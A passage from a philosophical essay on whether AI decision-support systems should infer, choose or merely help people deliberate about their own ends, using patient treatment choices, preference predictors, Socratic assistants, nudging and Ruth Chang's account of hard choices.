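This beats going ahead only if *e* is below 0.4. Now suppose the program has studied her for a year and is 95% sure. Going ahead scores 9 and leaving it to her scores 9.5 − 10*e*, so leaving it to her is better only if she is wrong less than 5% of the time. In this simple model, the program defers to her only while she is less likely to be mistaken than it is. Russell's uncertainty therefore protects her say over her ends less and less as the program learns. A designer could add a rule that the patient always decides, but that rule would need a justification other than the expected score.

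Current chatbots often fail to ask what the patient wants. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) examined models that advise people caring for elderly patients. Only 2.4% of the models' responses asked about the patient's preferences or recommended checking them when the caregiver was neutral, compared with 14.1% when the caregiver favoured an inferior option. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), a small pilot study, found that clinical language models differ in the values they favour by default and in how much they respond to what patients say they want. The weight given to length of life may therefore depend on which model a hospital bought.

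Wright and Sparks object that Russell leaves too much to people. They argue that people sometimes want things that aren't worth having, and that a machine that efficiently achieves pointless ends isn't really intelligent. They want machines to reason about which ends are good and to respond to reasons for adopting them. Their proposal comes much closer than Russell's to what Moor's rule forbids. They also give up Russell's main answer to the objection from self-determination, that the ends still come from us.

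### Whether inferring an end is a way of choosing it

Russell's answer works only if a system can find out someone's ends without choosing them. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* distinguishes two parts of *substituted judgment*, the principle that a relative or other surrogate should decide as an incapacitated adult patient would have decided. The first is a question about what the patient would have chosen, and the second is a moral claim that others ought to follow that choice. A system that only answers the question seems to choose nothing, provided the question has an answer.

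But the question must also specify which version of the patient it is about. The Bottom Line's *Shared Decision Making in Resuscitation Decisions* puts survival after a cardiac arrest in hospital at under 20%, and says patients often overestimate the benefits of resuscitation. Suppose a man wants to be resuscitated because he thinks it usually works, but would refuse if he knew the odds. A system that predicts his current answer will return yes, and one that predicts his informed answer will return no. Most people would want the second system. But suppose he would also refuse after a month with survivors who had brain damage, and accept after a month with his grandchildren. Either month would teach him something relevant, so a designer who builds in only one has largely settled his end for him.

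Yudkowsky recognizes this difficulty. He would let the extrapolation consider only the desires that people would want it to consider, and eventually rewrite its own procedure. But programmers still have to write the initial procedure. He accepts that their choice may have an enormous effect and remarks that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Inferring ends is therefore partly a way of choosing them, and more so the further the imagined person is from the real one. Predicting what the patient would think after decades of moral growth involves far more choosing by other people than inferring her weighting from her own considered answers, which involves very little.

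### Predicting what a patient would have chosen

The case for inference is strongest when a person can't choose at all. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She needs artificial nutrition to stay alive. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want the nutrition to continue.

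Relatives in this position already make their own inferences. The review *Reconstruction of patients' treatment preferences in disorders of consciousness* found that they rely on the patient's past remarks or, failing those, on her life history and personality. But Earp and colleagues report that when it is unclear which treatment is medically best, surrogates predict patients' preferences only slightly better than chance, even under ideal research conditions. Many surrogates also find the responsibility very distressing.

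In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a computer predictor of patients' treatment preferences. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, they wanted to survey large numbers of people about their characteristics, their attitudes and the treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate an incapacitated patient's preferences from those of similar people. Critics replied that this treats the patient as a member of a group and ignores her own reasons.

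Earp and colleagues answer with a personalised version called the P4. They would further train a general language model on material by or about one patient, such as emails, medical records and questionnaires she filled in while well. With her permission, they could add social media posts or purchases. The P4 would predict which treatment she would want, how she would want others to make the decision (for example, how much say her family should have) and how sure she would be.

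Nobody had built one in 2024. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Starke and colleagues, then tested a simpler predictor, using survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. The researchers trained one model on demographic facts, another on data likely to be in medical records, and a third on richer information about the person's preferences. Each predicted whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. All three did better than the participants' own partners, which is encouraging, but the most accurate was right only 70.6% of the time. That figure is also hard to judge without a baseline, since always giving the majority's answer could work quite well if the majority was large. And the models were predicting what people say they want, which may rest on the mistaken optimism about resuscitation described above.

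Two years after the original proposal, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, still had no finished prototype of the P4. They concede that no one can fully check its predictions, because the patient can't confirm them and may have changed if she recovers. Researchers can still test whether the P4 or human surrogates better predict healthy people's answers to hypothetical cases. People's preferences also change while they are well. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably, and concludes that a prediction should be only one component of the decision.

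A more basic criticism is that the P4 can't make personalized predictions of a patient's preferences. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that if a patient's emails and records show what she would want, her family and doctors should read them, with the dates and context that training removes. If the emails and records don't show this, the model falls back on general patterns from its original training, perhaps in a convincing imitation of her voice. Marchegiani would use AI to find the patient's relevant statements and show them word for word, and let her next of kin and doctors weigh them.

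This dilemma may leave out a middle case. A patient might never have mentioned feeding tubes but have written forty emails about her father's last years in a nursing home, none of which settles the question alone. A model might combine such clues better than a tired husband would, given how poorly surrogates predict patients' wishes. Experiments would have to test this, and Marchegiani is right that a family couldn't tell from the output whether the model had drawn on the emails or guessed.

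### An algorithm for clinical ethics

The Medical Ethics Advisor, or METHAD, deals with a different problem, in which a patient's wishes may be clear but conflict with what her doctors think is good for her. Meier and colleagues published a proof of concept in 2022, and Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues discuss it in *Automating Justice* (2022). METHAD uses *principlism*, an approach to medical ethics that weighs general principles such as respecting autonomy, doing good and avoiding harm. METHAD's designers chose principlism because it applies to many cases and because they could translate its principles into machine-readable values. They left out justice, another of the usual principles, to avoid building in political and economic assumptions.

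Rahimzadeh and colleagues reply that leaving justice out is itself a serious ethical choice, because hospitals already treat people unequally. They also reject Meier and colleagues' suggestion that machines might one day replace human ethical judgement in certain settings, such as emergencies that require more moral decisions than people can make. They think these systems should "support, not supplant" the people deciding, because people draw on several ethical frameworks at once and may rely on a program too much.

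Rahimzadeh and colleagues favour some uses of automation in their own work. Their example is DUOS, which helps committees decide whether researchers may use people's genetic data. It turns the conditions to which participants consented into standard terms and checks each request against them. Every applicant gets the same review, and can see why a request was refused and appeal. The participants have already decided what their data may be used for, so DUOS mainly applies their ends, which the objection allows. METHAD, by contrast, has to weigh a patient's wishes against her welfare, and no one has settled in advance how much each should count. Keeping a doctor in charge is some protection, but it doesn't show the doctor where the weights came from or whether they are any good.

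### People choose ends badly

These proposals all draw on a general argument from human fallibility. People want things they later regret, and whole societies have aimed at terrible things. If a system could foresee the regret, perhaps it should choose for them.

Many of the usual examples are mistakes about facts, not ends. Fred is wrong about what a box contains, and the man who overestimates resuscitation is wrong about survival rates. Somebody can tell them the facts, and they can then pursue their own ends more successfully. Fred's plan to murder Steve is a better example, since he might go on deceiving himself whatever anyone told him. But even a real mistake about ends doesn't show that a system would do better, because we would also need a standard for judging ends. Yudkowsky uses the person's own later judgement as the standard. This is a good answer when the person's regret is predictable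 and follows from something he already believes, as it does with Fred's view of hatred. It is much less convincing when the person would change so much that his present self couldn't understand his later one.

Yudkowsky says that in everyday life we shouldn't act on a friend's supposed volition beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because our predictions are unreliable and we are too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. He exempts his imagined machine from this limit because it would not have those weaknesses. The exemption doesn't cover existing systems, since developers with ordinary human failings build them, and the best resuscitation predictor in the Swiss study was wrong about three times in ten. For now, the argument from fallibility supports giving people better information, warning them about likely regret, and predicting the wishes of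 patients who can't speak. It gives little support to overruling a competent patient about how much comfort matters to her.

### People already take their ends from others

Rubel and colleagues accept that people can take ends from others and still hold them autonomously. A defender may ask why a program shouldn't be another source of ends, alongside parents, teachers, friends and doctors.

The argument goes further for infants, because someone has to settle ends for a person who doesn't have any yet. Yudkowsky worries that a machine serving each individual's volition might extrapolate a six-month-old into something hardly human, since the idea that babies should grow into ordinary people comes from their parents and genes and isn't in the baby's mind.

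That is a reason for parents to shape the ends of small children, but it doesn't justify their choosing for a grown woman. If her father still fixed the weight on length of life when she was forty, most people would object to him as strongly as to any program. Experts usually give advice, which she can weigh against advice from others. Culture is a better comparison, because it influences adults all the time without their permission. But a culture contains people who disagree, and she can argue with them, learn how they came to their views, and sometimes move away. She can do none of this with a weight in a hospital's software unless someone tells her it is there. If a program's recommendation came with reasons, had rivals and left her free to reject it, it would be advice. The comparison would then be fair, and the objection would lose most of its force.

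### Choosing to delegate

The argument from consent is harder to answer. A competent adult who lets a system settle some of her ends may be exercising her autonomy, and stopping her would interfere with it. Earp and colleagues make this point about voluntary use of the P4. People already delegate to each other in this way. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports that most patients want their loved ones to make treatment decisions for them if they become unable to. But their consent depends partly on what they know. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% still give priority to family involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know what the patient would prefer.

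Besides being informed, a delegation should meet two conditions much like those Kuflik sets for deferring to experts. It should be *revocable*, meaning that the person can take the decision back without serious loss, and it should have her *continuing endorsement*, meaning that she still accepts the arrangement when she looks at what it has done. A woman who lets a program plan her weekends, and drops it when she notices that she never sees her friends any more, hasn't given up anything important. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion that would bring the P4 close to meeting these conditions. The program would draft instructions for a patient's future care while she is still well, and she would correct and approve them.

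This answer has several limits. A patient can approve the draft today, but the P4 is meant for a time when she can't revoke anything. If she is among the 30% whose preferences change unpredictably, her approval may be out of date by then. Her written instructions have the same weakness, so this is no reason to prefer them to the P4, but consent alone can't show that the result is what she would want.

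Her endorsement also proves little if the system has gradually changed the ends by which she judges it. Kuflik's test had the same problem. One could require that she would have approved of the changes at the beginning, but that would also rule out changes that come from learning, including learning from other people. There may be no general test for telling growth from manipulation, but it probably helps if she can see what the system is doing.

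Some people want to bind themselves. A nun who takes lifelong vows gives up much of her future choice over ends, and many would say she exercises her autonomy in doing so. If vows like hers are legitimate, not every acceptable delegation has to be revocable, only those that leave the person in charge of what she delegates. An opponent of permanent delegation to a machine then has to explain why it is worse than taking such vows. Perhaps it is worse because a patient who hands her ends to a program may stop thinking about them altogether, while the nun goes on interpreting her vows and living by them, but that wouldn't be true of every patient.

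The argument from consent is weakest for Yudkowsky's own proposal. His programmers may switch the machine off until the last decision, after which it runs irrevocably. He builds a kind of revocability into the machine itself, so that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." But someone who objected would then depend on the system having predicted her objection correctly and given it enough weight against everyone else's wishes. She may also never have agreed to the arrangement, a problem it shares with rule by algorithm in government.

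## The case for systems that help people deliberate

People who defend decision support accept the argument from self-determination but think it rules out less than it seems to. The argument's third premise says that if a system settles how much a longer life is worth to a patient, she hasn't decided that herself. This premise applies to systems that settle ends, so it doesn't rule out a system that leaves the decision with her and helps her make it well.

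Defenders add that people without such help don't fully control their ends either, because they often fail to act on them. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, describe someone who cares about the environment but throws her empty cup in the wrong bin because she doesn't know what it is made of or where the contents of each bin go. Governments make larger mistakes of the same kind. In the 1990s, outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India led to military quarantines, but HIV, tuberculosis and malaria did not, although they caused more illness and death.

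Defenders agree much less about what the help should consist of.

### An advisor that applies the user's values

Giubilini and Savulescu propose an *artificial moral advisor*, a program that works out what people ought to do given the principles they enter. It gathers information, sorts it by the user's criteria and shows which option best meets them. A smartphone app already did something similar for diners by finding restaurants that served vegan, vegetarian or humanely raised food.

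They model the advisor on Roderick Firth's *ideal observer*, an imaginary judge who knows all the non-moral facts, can hold them all in mind at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Firth's judge reached verdicts that didn't depend on anyone's point of view, whereas the advisor's verdicts about what you ought to do are conditional on your principles.

The patient choosing between treatments A and B might enter a weight of 0.7 on length of life, and the advisor would recommend A. It could also show her how closely B fits her values. If she had no number, it could ask her what she thinks is right in various situations and derive rules from her answers. In this basic version, she sets the weight herself, or at least gives the considered answers from which the advisor infers it.

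Other people have a say too. Giubilini and Savulescu want a panel of experts to build in *moral filters* that limit which principles the advisor will accept, so that it never advises killing or stealing, for example. Most users would never notice the filters, but they might matter in a hospital, since people disagree about whether withdrawing a feeding tube counts as killing. They also imagine ready-made versions, such as an advisor that Catholic experts have programmed for people who want to be good Catholics but don't know what this requires in a particular case. A patient who used that version would have chosen the experts who set the weight. Giubilini and Savulescu say the program would ideally be a "moral adviser and perhaps even persuader", which would do much more than apply what she entered.

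Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, think this design leaves the user too passive. Once she has entered her values, she only has to accept or reject the result, and she needn't understand how it followed from them. If the program stopped working, she might decide no better than she did before she had it. *Limitations of Computational Morality* cites a similar remark by the philosopher Sven Nyholm, that using AI to act as if one were more intelligent is easier than becoming more intelligent. Lara and Deckers also object that the program applies her values without encouraging her to question them. As *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* points out, people's values often change, and people don't always recognise the values they hold, so the patient's 0.7 may be little more than a guess.

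Giubilini and Savulescu have a partial answer. Suppose the patient enters 0.7, sees that the advisor recommends A, and is dismayed. She now has a reason to lower the weight, or to look again at why B appeals to her. They describe this as moving towards *reflective equilibrium*, a state in which someone's principles fit her judgements about particular cases. In their example, the advisor tells a utilitarian to give half his income to charity. He may decide to give a third instead, or he may decide that he isn't a utilitarian. But this only happens when the advice surprises the user. A patient who guessed 0.7 and has no strong feelings about A will take A without ever finding out that her weight was a guess.

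### An assistant that only asks questions

Lara and Deckers want a program that has no list of values to fill in and doesn't deliver a verdict. The user gives the first answer to her problem and has the last word. In between, the program tests her reasoning, as Socrates tested the people he talked to. Suppose the patient says she will take A because a mother should live as long as she can. The assistant might then do the following:

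1. It checks her facts. She believes A will give her two more years, and the assistant tells her that eight months is typical.
2. It asks what her words mean, for instance whether "live" includes months when she is too ill to see anyone.
3. It looks for flaws in the argument. She once advised her own mother to refuse a similar treatment, so what is different now?
4. It tells her about the main positions in ethics and about common opinion, in case she wants to think again where she departs from them.
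5. It warns her about anything that may be clouding her judgement, such as a bad night's sleep.
6. Once she has decided, it helps her carry out the decision.

She may never arrive at a number, but if she does, she has settled it herself. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara develops the idea into a conversational program called SocrAI. A much earlier teaching program with a similar aim presented the real case of Dax Cowart, who had been badly burned and wanted his doctors to stop treating him. Users watched interviews with Cowart, his doctor, his mother and others. From time to time the program asked whether the doctors should let him die, then offered material that might change the user's mind.

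A Socratic assistant is supposed to favour no particular values, but it is doubtful that the one Lara and Deckers describe is neutral. *AI Moral Enhancement* notes that comparing a user's judgement with what others find plausible already brings in some moral content. So does the demand for consistency. If a user justifies one action by the happiness of everyone and another by respect for a person whatever the consequences, Lara and Deckers want the assistant to press her for a further criterion that reconciles the two. Yet many thoughtful people have several basic values and no master value above them. *AI Moral Enhancement* also argues, as part of its case against machines that make moral decisions, that a person who denies that consistency is good makes no logical error. If that is right, an assistant that presses for consistency is promoting a value and so isn't neutral, though the bias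 is mild because most people share that value.

Being questioned also takes time and energy. It may suit a patient who has two weeks to decide, but probably not one who is in severe pain. Hardly anyone would want it for a minor choice, such as which eggs to buy.

### An agent that keeps a record of values

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, propose a further design, for assistants that plan and act for people in their daily lives. They worry that such assistants could cause *value collapse*, in which people drift away from the many things they cared about towards a few that are easy to optimise. An assistant that maximises whatever its user says she wants will reinforce her impulses, but one that guesses at her "true" values may get them badly wrong. Their *value-stewardship agents* would keep a structured record of the user's values that she can inspect and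 dispute, and would make plans that serve her immediate goals without eroding her other values.

One format for the record lists what a person pays attention to when she makes a choice that matters to her, without assigning weights. If someone says she wants to live healthily, the agent would ask what she cares about in health. She may care more about vitality and enjoying exercise than about good test results. The patient's record might mention talking to the guests at her daughter's wedding, cooking for friends, and not turning her daughter into a nurse. When she asked the agent to arrange treatment A, it would look for a schedule that left June free. If there wasn't one, a useful agent would tell her so, and she would have to decide whether treatment A or a free June mattered more.

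A record might also help with the weakness in Kuflik's test for acceptable deference, because the patient could compare her present ends with an entry from two years ago. The comparison wouldn't show whether a change was for the worse, since she may have learned something in the meantime. Edelman and colleagues suggest that a new value is an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in the old one. It may also be an improvement if it explains how to handle a conflict between values. For example, respect for the person one is talking to might explain when to be honest and when to be tactful. Somebody still has to judge what counts as an error, but the patient could do that herself using the record.

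She therefore decides what matters, but only within the designers' definition of a value. Edelman and colleagues want to exclude passing fads, addictions and anything she wants only as a means to something else. They cite an interview study on how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some participants first said it should tell the girl not to have one, citing the Bible. After a language model asked them to reflect, they spoke of opportunities for her to consult trusted mentors and to connect the choice to her own faith. The researchers took these later answers to be the participants' underlying values. A believer might reply that obedience to scripture was the value, and that the interview had replaced it with something vaguer. At present this is mostly an argument about plans, since Edelman and colleagues say that few implementations exist.

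### Overwhelmed or steered

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, argues that people will increasingly need help deliberating. Modern life has multiplied the choices they face, and AI will multiply them further. Those who manage without help may lose what he calls *agency*, the ability to act effectively, especially if they are competing with people who use AI. Those who let software frame their choices face a second danger, which he calls "autocomplete for life". They may lose their autonomy, because the priorities that determine where they end up will be less and less their own.

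One possible compromise is for software to *nudge* people, steering them gently towards what is good for them while leaving every option open. The standard example is an employer who enrols staff in a pension plan by default and lets them opt out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who helped to popularise the idea, argues that objecting to nudges in general is pointless because every choice has to be presented in some way. The employer must make either joining or not joining the default, or else require everyone to choose, and even then the wording of the form may influence them. Sunstein accepts that some nudges are wrong, such as those that serve illicit ends, and that officials should be open about what they are doing and avoid manipulation.

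Koralus doubts that framing is as powerful as this suggests. For many choices, he says, many equivalent wordings produce roughly the same result, and at least one well-known framing effect weakens with experience. He also points out that a frame can arise without anyone designing it. Many old cities grew up gradually, so it would be odd to conclude that urban planning is inevitable just because people live in cities. Sunstein reaches his conclusion partly by stretching "choice architecture" to cover a gust of wind or a full moon. Koralus concedes that some defaults are necessary, since nobody has the attention to consider every choice.

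His comparison with old cities is less helpful for software. A program that shows the patient A and B has to put one of them first, and its designers determine the order, even if they never think about it. Sunstein is right that they can't avoid framing the choice, but they don't have to pick the frame that produces the answer they prefer. They could randomize the order, or describe both treatments in months gained and also in days without nausea.

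Koralus has other objections to AI nudging that would hold even if all framing were unavoidable. Sunstein suggests that AI could tailor nudges to individuals, because a single default or warning label doesn't suit everybody. Koralus replies that tailoring makes nudges harder to challenge. If a hospital's program steers one patient towards A and the next towards B, they can talk to each other without noticing any pattern.

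He also thinks that widespread nudging would make people worse at learning. A nudge depends on somebody's model of the world, and people who meet every decision through that model have fewer chances to discover that it is wrong. For much of the twentieth century, employees could often accept whatever pension came with the job, but this habit served them badly after the financial environment changed and governments introduced reforms. A sensible default today might leave people just as unprepared for the next change. Ruth Chang has argued that people partly discover their values by making decisions, so a system that frames most of their decisions could also narrow the criteria by which they judge it.

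His solution is for AI to change people's minds as a good philosophy tutor does, mainly by raising questions. Suppose a student thinks that knowledge is justified true belief. The tutor asks her about a man who looks at his watch at noon and believes that it is noon, unaware that the watch is broken and happens to show the right time. She will probably decide that he doesn't know the time, and give up her definition. Her new view is her own, even though the tutor raised the question, because she reached it using her own judgment.

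Koralus calls the goal *erotetic equilibrium*, from the Greek word for questioning. A judgement is in this state if the person would still hold it after considering any question from an appropriate range. She doesn't have to work through them all, which would take forever, as long as she responds to the ones that come up. She can ignore some questions altogether, such as whether there are lovelier friends at another table when she is enjoying dinner with her own.

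People who have thought about a subject together tend to develop a shared sense of which questions to test a judgement against. Koralus calls a structured set of such questions an *inquiry complex*, and wants AI systems to help users with these questions. For the patient, the set might include what palliative nurses and people who have had treatment A have learned to ask. He adds that she should control the system, that it should keep her deliberations private, and that she should be able to choose among competing sets of questions.

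### Who chooses the questions

A tool that selects the questions may already be directing the answer. Suppose the patient's weight on length of life starts at 0.6, just below the threshold of 0.625 at which A overtakes B. The assistant asks how she would feel about missing the wedding, and the weight rises to 0.7. It then asks how she would feel if her daughter had to leave the reception to look after her, and the weight falls to 0.55. Both questions are fair and she answers both honestly, but she takes A if the conversation ends after the first question and B if it ends after the second.

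Defenders of decision support largely concede this. Koralus says that asking questions doesn't in itself preserve autonomy, since a sophist can look much like a philosopher, and that a tutor's own view will guide the choice of questions. Edelman and colleagues observe that a person could be asked to make infinitely many comparisons, so choosing a few requires some theory of what values are. For instance, to find out whether someone cares about integrity, an interviewer must already know to ask about promises that are hard to keep.

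But erotetic equilibrium also suggests that leaving out a question distorts the patient's decision only if the question would have changed it. She can investigate this in a way that she can't when a system simply gives her a weight. She can ask for the questions that count most strongly against her current choice, invite her daughter or a nurse to add their own, and return to the decision the next day. If she still chooses A, it is hard to argue that the assistant chose it for her.

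This reply is incomplete, because somebody has to decide which questions are relevant, and Koralus admits that no inquiry could fully settle that. He hopes that a market in question sets will prevent any one designer from controlling the range of questions. That may be optimistic, since a patient who is frightened of A could choose the set that leads most comfortably to B. Still, some variety seems better than none. Doctors also select what to ask, but their habits differ and a patient can get a second opinion, whereas a single program might give everyone in the country the same few questions.

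Koralus disagrees with Lara and Deckers about neutrality. They want an assistant with no ethical perspective of its own, but he thinks a system can help people seek the truth only if it is also seeking it, from a standpoint with some independence. His view seems more realistic, because a patient can allow for a slant she knows about much more easily than one the designers say isn't there.

### Protecting skill and values at work

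Good questions may not be enough for someone who uses a system every day. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) concerns people such as doctors, whose decisions AI increasingly supports. It discusses *domain-specific autonomy*, the capacity to govern one's own actions within a particular area of skill, which requires competence in that area and values that are authentically one's own. A doctor could lose this autonomy in the clinic but keep it in other areas of life.

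Buijsman and colleagues don't object to every loss of skill. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided may be no worse off if she writes better code with help. They regard losing control over one's decisions and values as much more serious, which is close to the objection's distinction between means and ends. They see three dangers for the doctor. She may be unable to tell when the system is wrong, she may become less able to judge without it, and she may absorb its values without noticing. If her program ranks treatments by survival, she might after some years give comfort less weight without ever deciding to. They hold that a change of values can be authentic only if the person is at least able to become aware of it.

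They propose design measures against each danger. One is to warn users when a case is unlike those in the system's training data, or when there is evidence that the system doesn't take into account. NarxCare, a program that estimates whether a patient asking for opioids may be addicted, can count painkillers that the patient bought for a pet, so flagging prescriptions from vets would prompt the doctor to reconsider. Another measure is to give people and machines separate tasks, because people are poor at watching for rare mistakes. In a Swedish study of breast screening, a radiologist and an AI system examined the images independently, and patients had more tests if either raised a warning. Where a person and a system have to share a task, regular practice without the system may preserve the person's skill.

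Those measures mainly protect competence. To protect values, Buijsman and colleagues recommend *positive friction*, meaning deliberate interruptions that make the user stop and reflect, and systems that adapt to their users' values instead of pulling users towards their own. Adaptation matters most for people outside the Western societies whose values dominate many current models. But the two recommendations can conflict. A system that fits the doctor's values closely rarely prompts her to question them, which was Lara and Deckers' complaint about the artificial moral advisor. There is still reason to have both, because a system with very different values would interrupt her so often that she couldn't consider each shift properly. How much friction is enough is an empirical question that Buijsman and colleagues say needs more research.

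Separating tasks could also be useful for ends. Before the program shows its ranking of A and B, the doctor could write down what the patient has said she wants from the next year. The doctor and patient could then see any difference between the note and the ranking.

None of this will help much if the institution punishes disagreement. Doctors who prescribe more opioids than NarxCare advises may become known as overprescribers, and they then risk losing their licences or even prosecution. This gives them a strong reason to defer to the program, even though the decision is officially theirs.

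### Deciding what to delegate

Nobody can deliberate about everything, even with help, so defenders of decision support need a rule about which decisions people may hand over. A common answer is that people should decide this for themselves. The Asilomar AI Principles, from a 2017 conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, include a principle of human control, under which humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems, to accomplish objectives that humans have chosen. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues propose a "decide-to-delegate" model in *AI4People* (2018). People keep the power to decide which decisions to make, and may give one up if the gain, in efficacy for example, outweighs the loss of control. They should in principle be able to take back any decision they delegate.

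The two rules may conflict when someone wants to delegate the choice of an end. If the patient tells a program to pick the weight for her, she has decided to delegate, and the *AI4People* rule seems to permit this as long as she can change her mind. The Asilomar principle seems not to, because it reserves objectives for humans, although she could reply that her objective was to be spared the decision. Neither rule specifies *which* humans should choose. When a hospital buys a program with a fixed weight, its human managers have also decided to delegate, but that doesn't help the patient.

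Chatbot users depend on where developers draw these lines. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to look past a user's immediate request to her deeper goals, and to respect her right to make decisions about her own life. It also wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, partly because one model talks to so many people, and to avoid encouraging reliance that a person wouldn't endorse on reflection. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI says the assistant should not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by selective emphasis, and should leave them able to make their own decisions.

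Both companies also set limits that users cannot change, much like moral filters, and let businesses that build on their models adjust or restrict what the models do. When a patient consults a hospital's chatbot, the developer's limits and the hospital's instructions may therefore constrain the answers before her own values affect them.

Edelman and colleagues doubt that written principles of this kind can guide a model reliably, because the same words can be applied in different ways. Suppose a developer tells a model to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help him pass, refusing might help him learn, and explaining the ideas without the answers might do some of both. Respecting the patient's right to decide could likewise mean calculating from the 0.7 she typed, asking her where the number came from, or explaining the two treatments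 and recommending neither.

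## Whether the right ends exist before anyone chooses them

When a program explains two options without recommending either, its designers may be withholding a good answer out of respect for the user, or there may be no answer until she chooses. Most proposals for letting systems settle ends assume that an answer already exists. Coherent extrapolated volition is meant to determine what people would want if they knew more, and the P4 is meant to predict what an unconscious patient would have chosen. If a person's right ends exist before she chooses them, a good enough predictor might find them before she does, and it is hard to see why she should have to work them out without its help. But if choosing is part of what makes an end right for her, there is nothing for the predictor to find until she has chosen.

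The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that choosing does play this part in what she calls *hard choices*. Her examples include choosing a career, where to live, and whether to have children.

### Two careers and a pay rise

Suppose a graduate is choosing between law, which would give her financial security, and philosophy, which would give her intellectual excitement. She has thought hard about both and judges that neither would be a better career for her. It is tempting to conclude that they are equally good. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, uses the *small-improvement argument* to show that they are not:

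1. Law is neither better nor worse than philosophy as a career for her.
2. Law with a slightly higher salary is better than law without it.
3. Law with the higher salary is still not better than philosophy.
4. If law and philosophy were equally good, anything better than law would also be better than philosophy, which contradicts 3. So they are not equally good.
5. Law is therefore neither better than philosophy, nor worse, nor equally good.

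The third premise gives the argument most of its force. In the version in Kozlovski (2023), *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, someone is choosing between accountancy and music, and the accountancy job is improved by an extra $500 a year. If the two jobs had been exactly level, the $500 should have made accountancy the better choice, but someone torn between them could reasonably remain torn. Chang cites empirical work by Messerli and Reuter suggesting that people do make such judgements.

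No single objective function can reproduce the graduate's judgments. If law scores 8 out of 10 for security and 4 for excitement, philosophy scores 4 and 8, and both aims count equally, then each career averages 6. When the raise lifts law's security score to 8.2, law averages 6.1 and wins. Unequal weights would put one career ahead from the start. The formula can represent a graduate who prefers law, one who prefers philosophy, or one who would be happy to toss a coin, but not the graduate in the example.

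Chang concludes that two things can be comparable without one being better or the two being equally good. She calls this fourth relation *parity*. Two options are on a par when they are very different in kind but in the same neighbourhood of value overall. She compares them to two student essays that both deserve a B, one original but poorly developed and the other solid but unoriginal. If one option is better, the difference in value favours it; if they are equally good, there is no difference; and if they are on a par, there is a difference, but it favours neither. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), she says that lengths and weights have to be greater, smaller or equal, and that people have wrongly assumed the same of values.

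Parity is also not transitive. The better-paid law career is on a par with philosophy, and philosophy is on a par with the original law career, but the better-paid law career is better than the original. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) think that conflicts of this sort are difficult for robots on any theory of value, and that the non-transitivity of parity makes them considerably harder.

### What committing does

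The graduate has now run out of reasons to prefer either career. Chang thinks she can create new ones by *committing* to intellectual excitement, which means putting herself behind it as something her life will be about. The excitement of philosophy then gives her a reason she didn't have before, and it may become true that she has most reason to be a philosopher. Another graduate with the same two offers might commit to security, and it might become true that she has most reason to be a lawyer, without either graduate being mistaken about which career was better.

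She may also *drift*, which for Chang means choosing an option intentionally without standing behind any feature of it. She might go into law because it is the easiest path or would please her parents. Chang says law schools have many drifters. Drifting is rational too, since she isn't acting against any reason.

The claim that people can create reasons by an act of will is much more controversial than the claim that some options are on a par. Chang compares willing something to be a reason with stipulating what a word will mean. Each makes sense only if it can succeed. Promises create reasons because of a prior principle that people should keep their word, but she thinks it implausible that any principle independent of the will could explain how willing creates reasons. A sceptic can reply that people have authority over what their own words mean, but that whether they have similar authority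 over their reasons is the point in dispute. The sceptic can also explain, without appealing to the will, why the graduate's reasons change. After two years in philosophy she has friends, half a thesis and a reputation to lose, and these would give her reasons to stay even if an app had enrolled her.

Chang thinks this power has limits. Commitments create reasons only within the constraints set by the reasons a person already has, so nobody can make murder right by committing to it. A commitment can also end at any moment, as when someone gets cold feet before a wedding.

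The argument against prediction follows from this. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports Chang's view that a machine might predict how someone would commit, but that its values would differ from the person's if the person never actually committed. Suppose an app correctly predicts that the graduate will commit to excitement next spring, and starts turning down legal interviews for her in January. She has no more reason to give up those interviews in January than she had before, so the app should not decline them on the basis of a commitment she has not yet made.

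This argument rests on two separate claims, that neither career was better before she chose and that her choice made one of them better. The first is enough to rebut the idea that a machine can identify which career is better for her. The second is less secure, but it is needed to show that even a perfect prediction of her choice leaves something out.

Even if both are true, they don't show that she has to choose before the machine does. People sometimes commit to careers their parents picked. An app could enrol her in philosophy and leave it to her to commit, and going along with the app would closely resemble drifting, which Chang counts as rational. Kozlovski goes further and argues that in a hard choice people are authors and not detectives, and that delegating such choices fundamentally harms their agency. That seems right about someone who delegates all of them, but someone who lets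 an app choose one of her jobs and then commits fully to it has given up much less agency.

### Ignorance, incomparability or vagueness

All of this depends on hard choices being cases of parity, which many philosophers dispute. The alternative accounts have different implications for the claim that a machine knows better.

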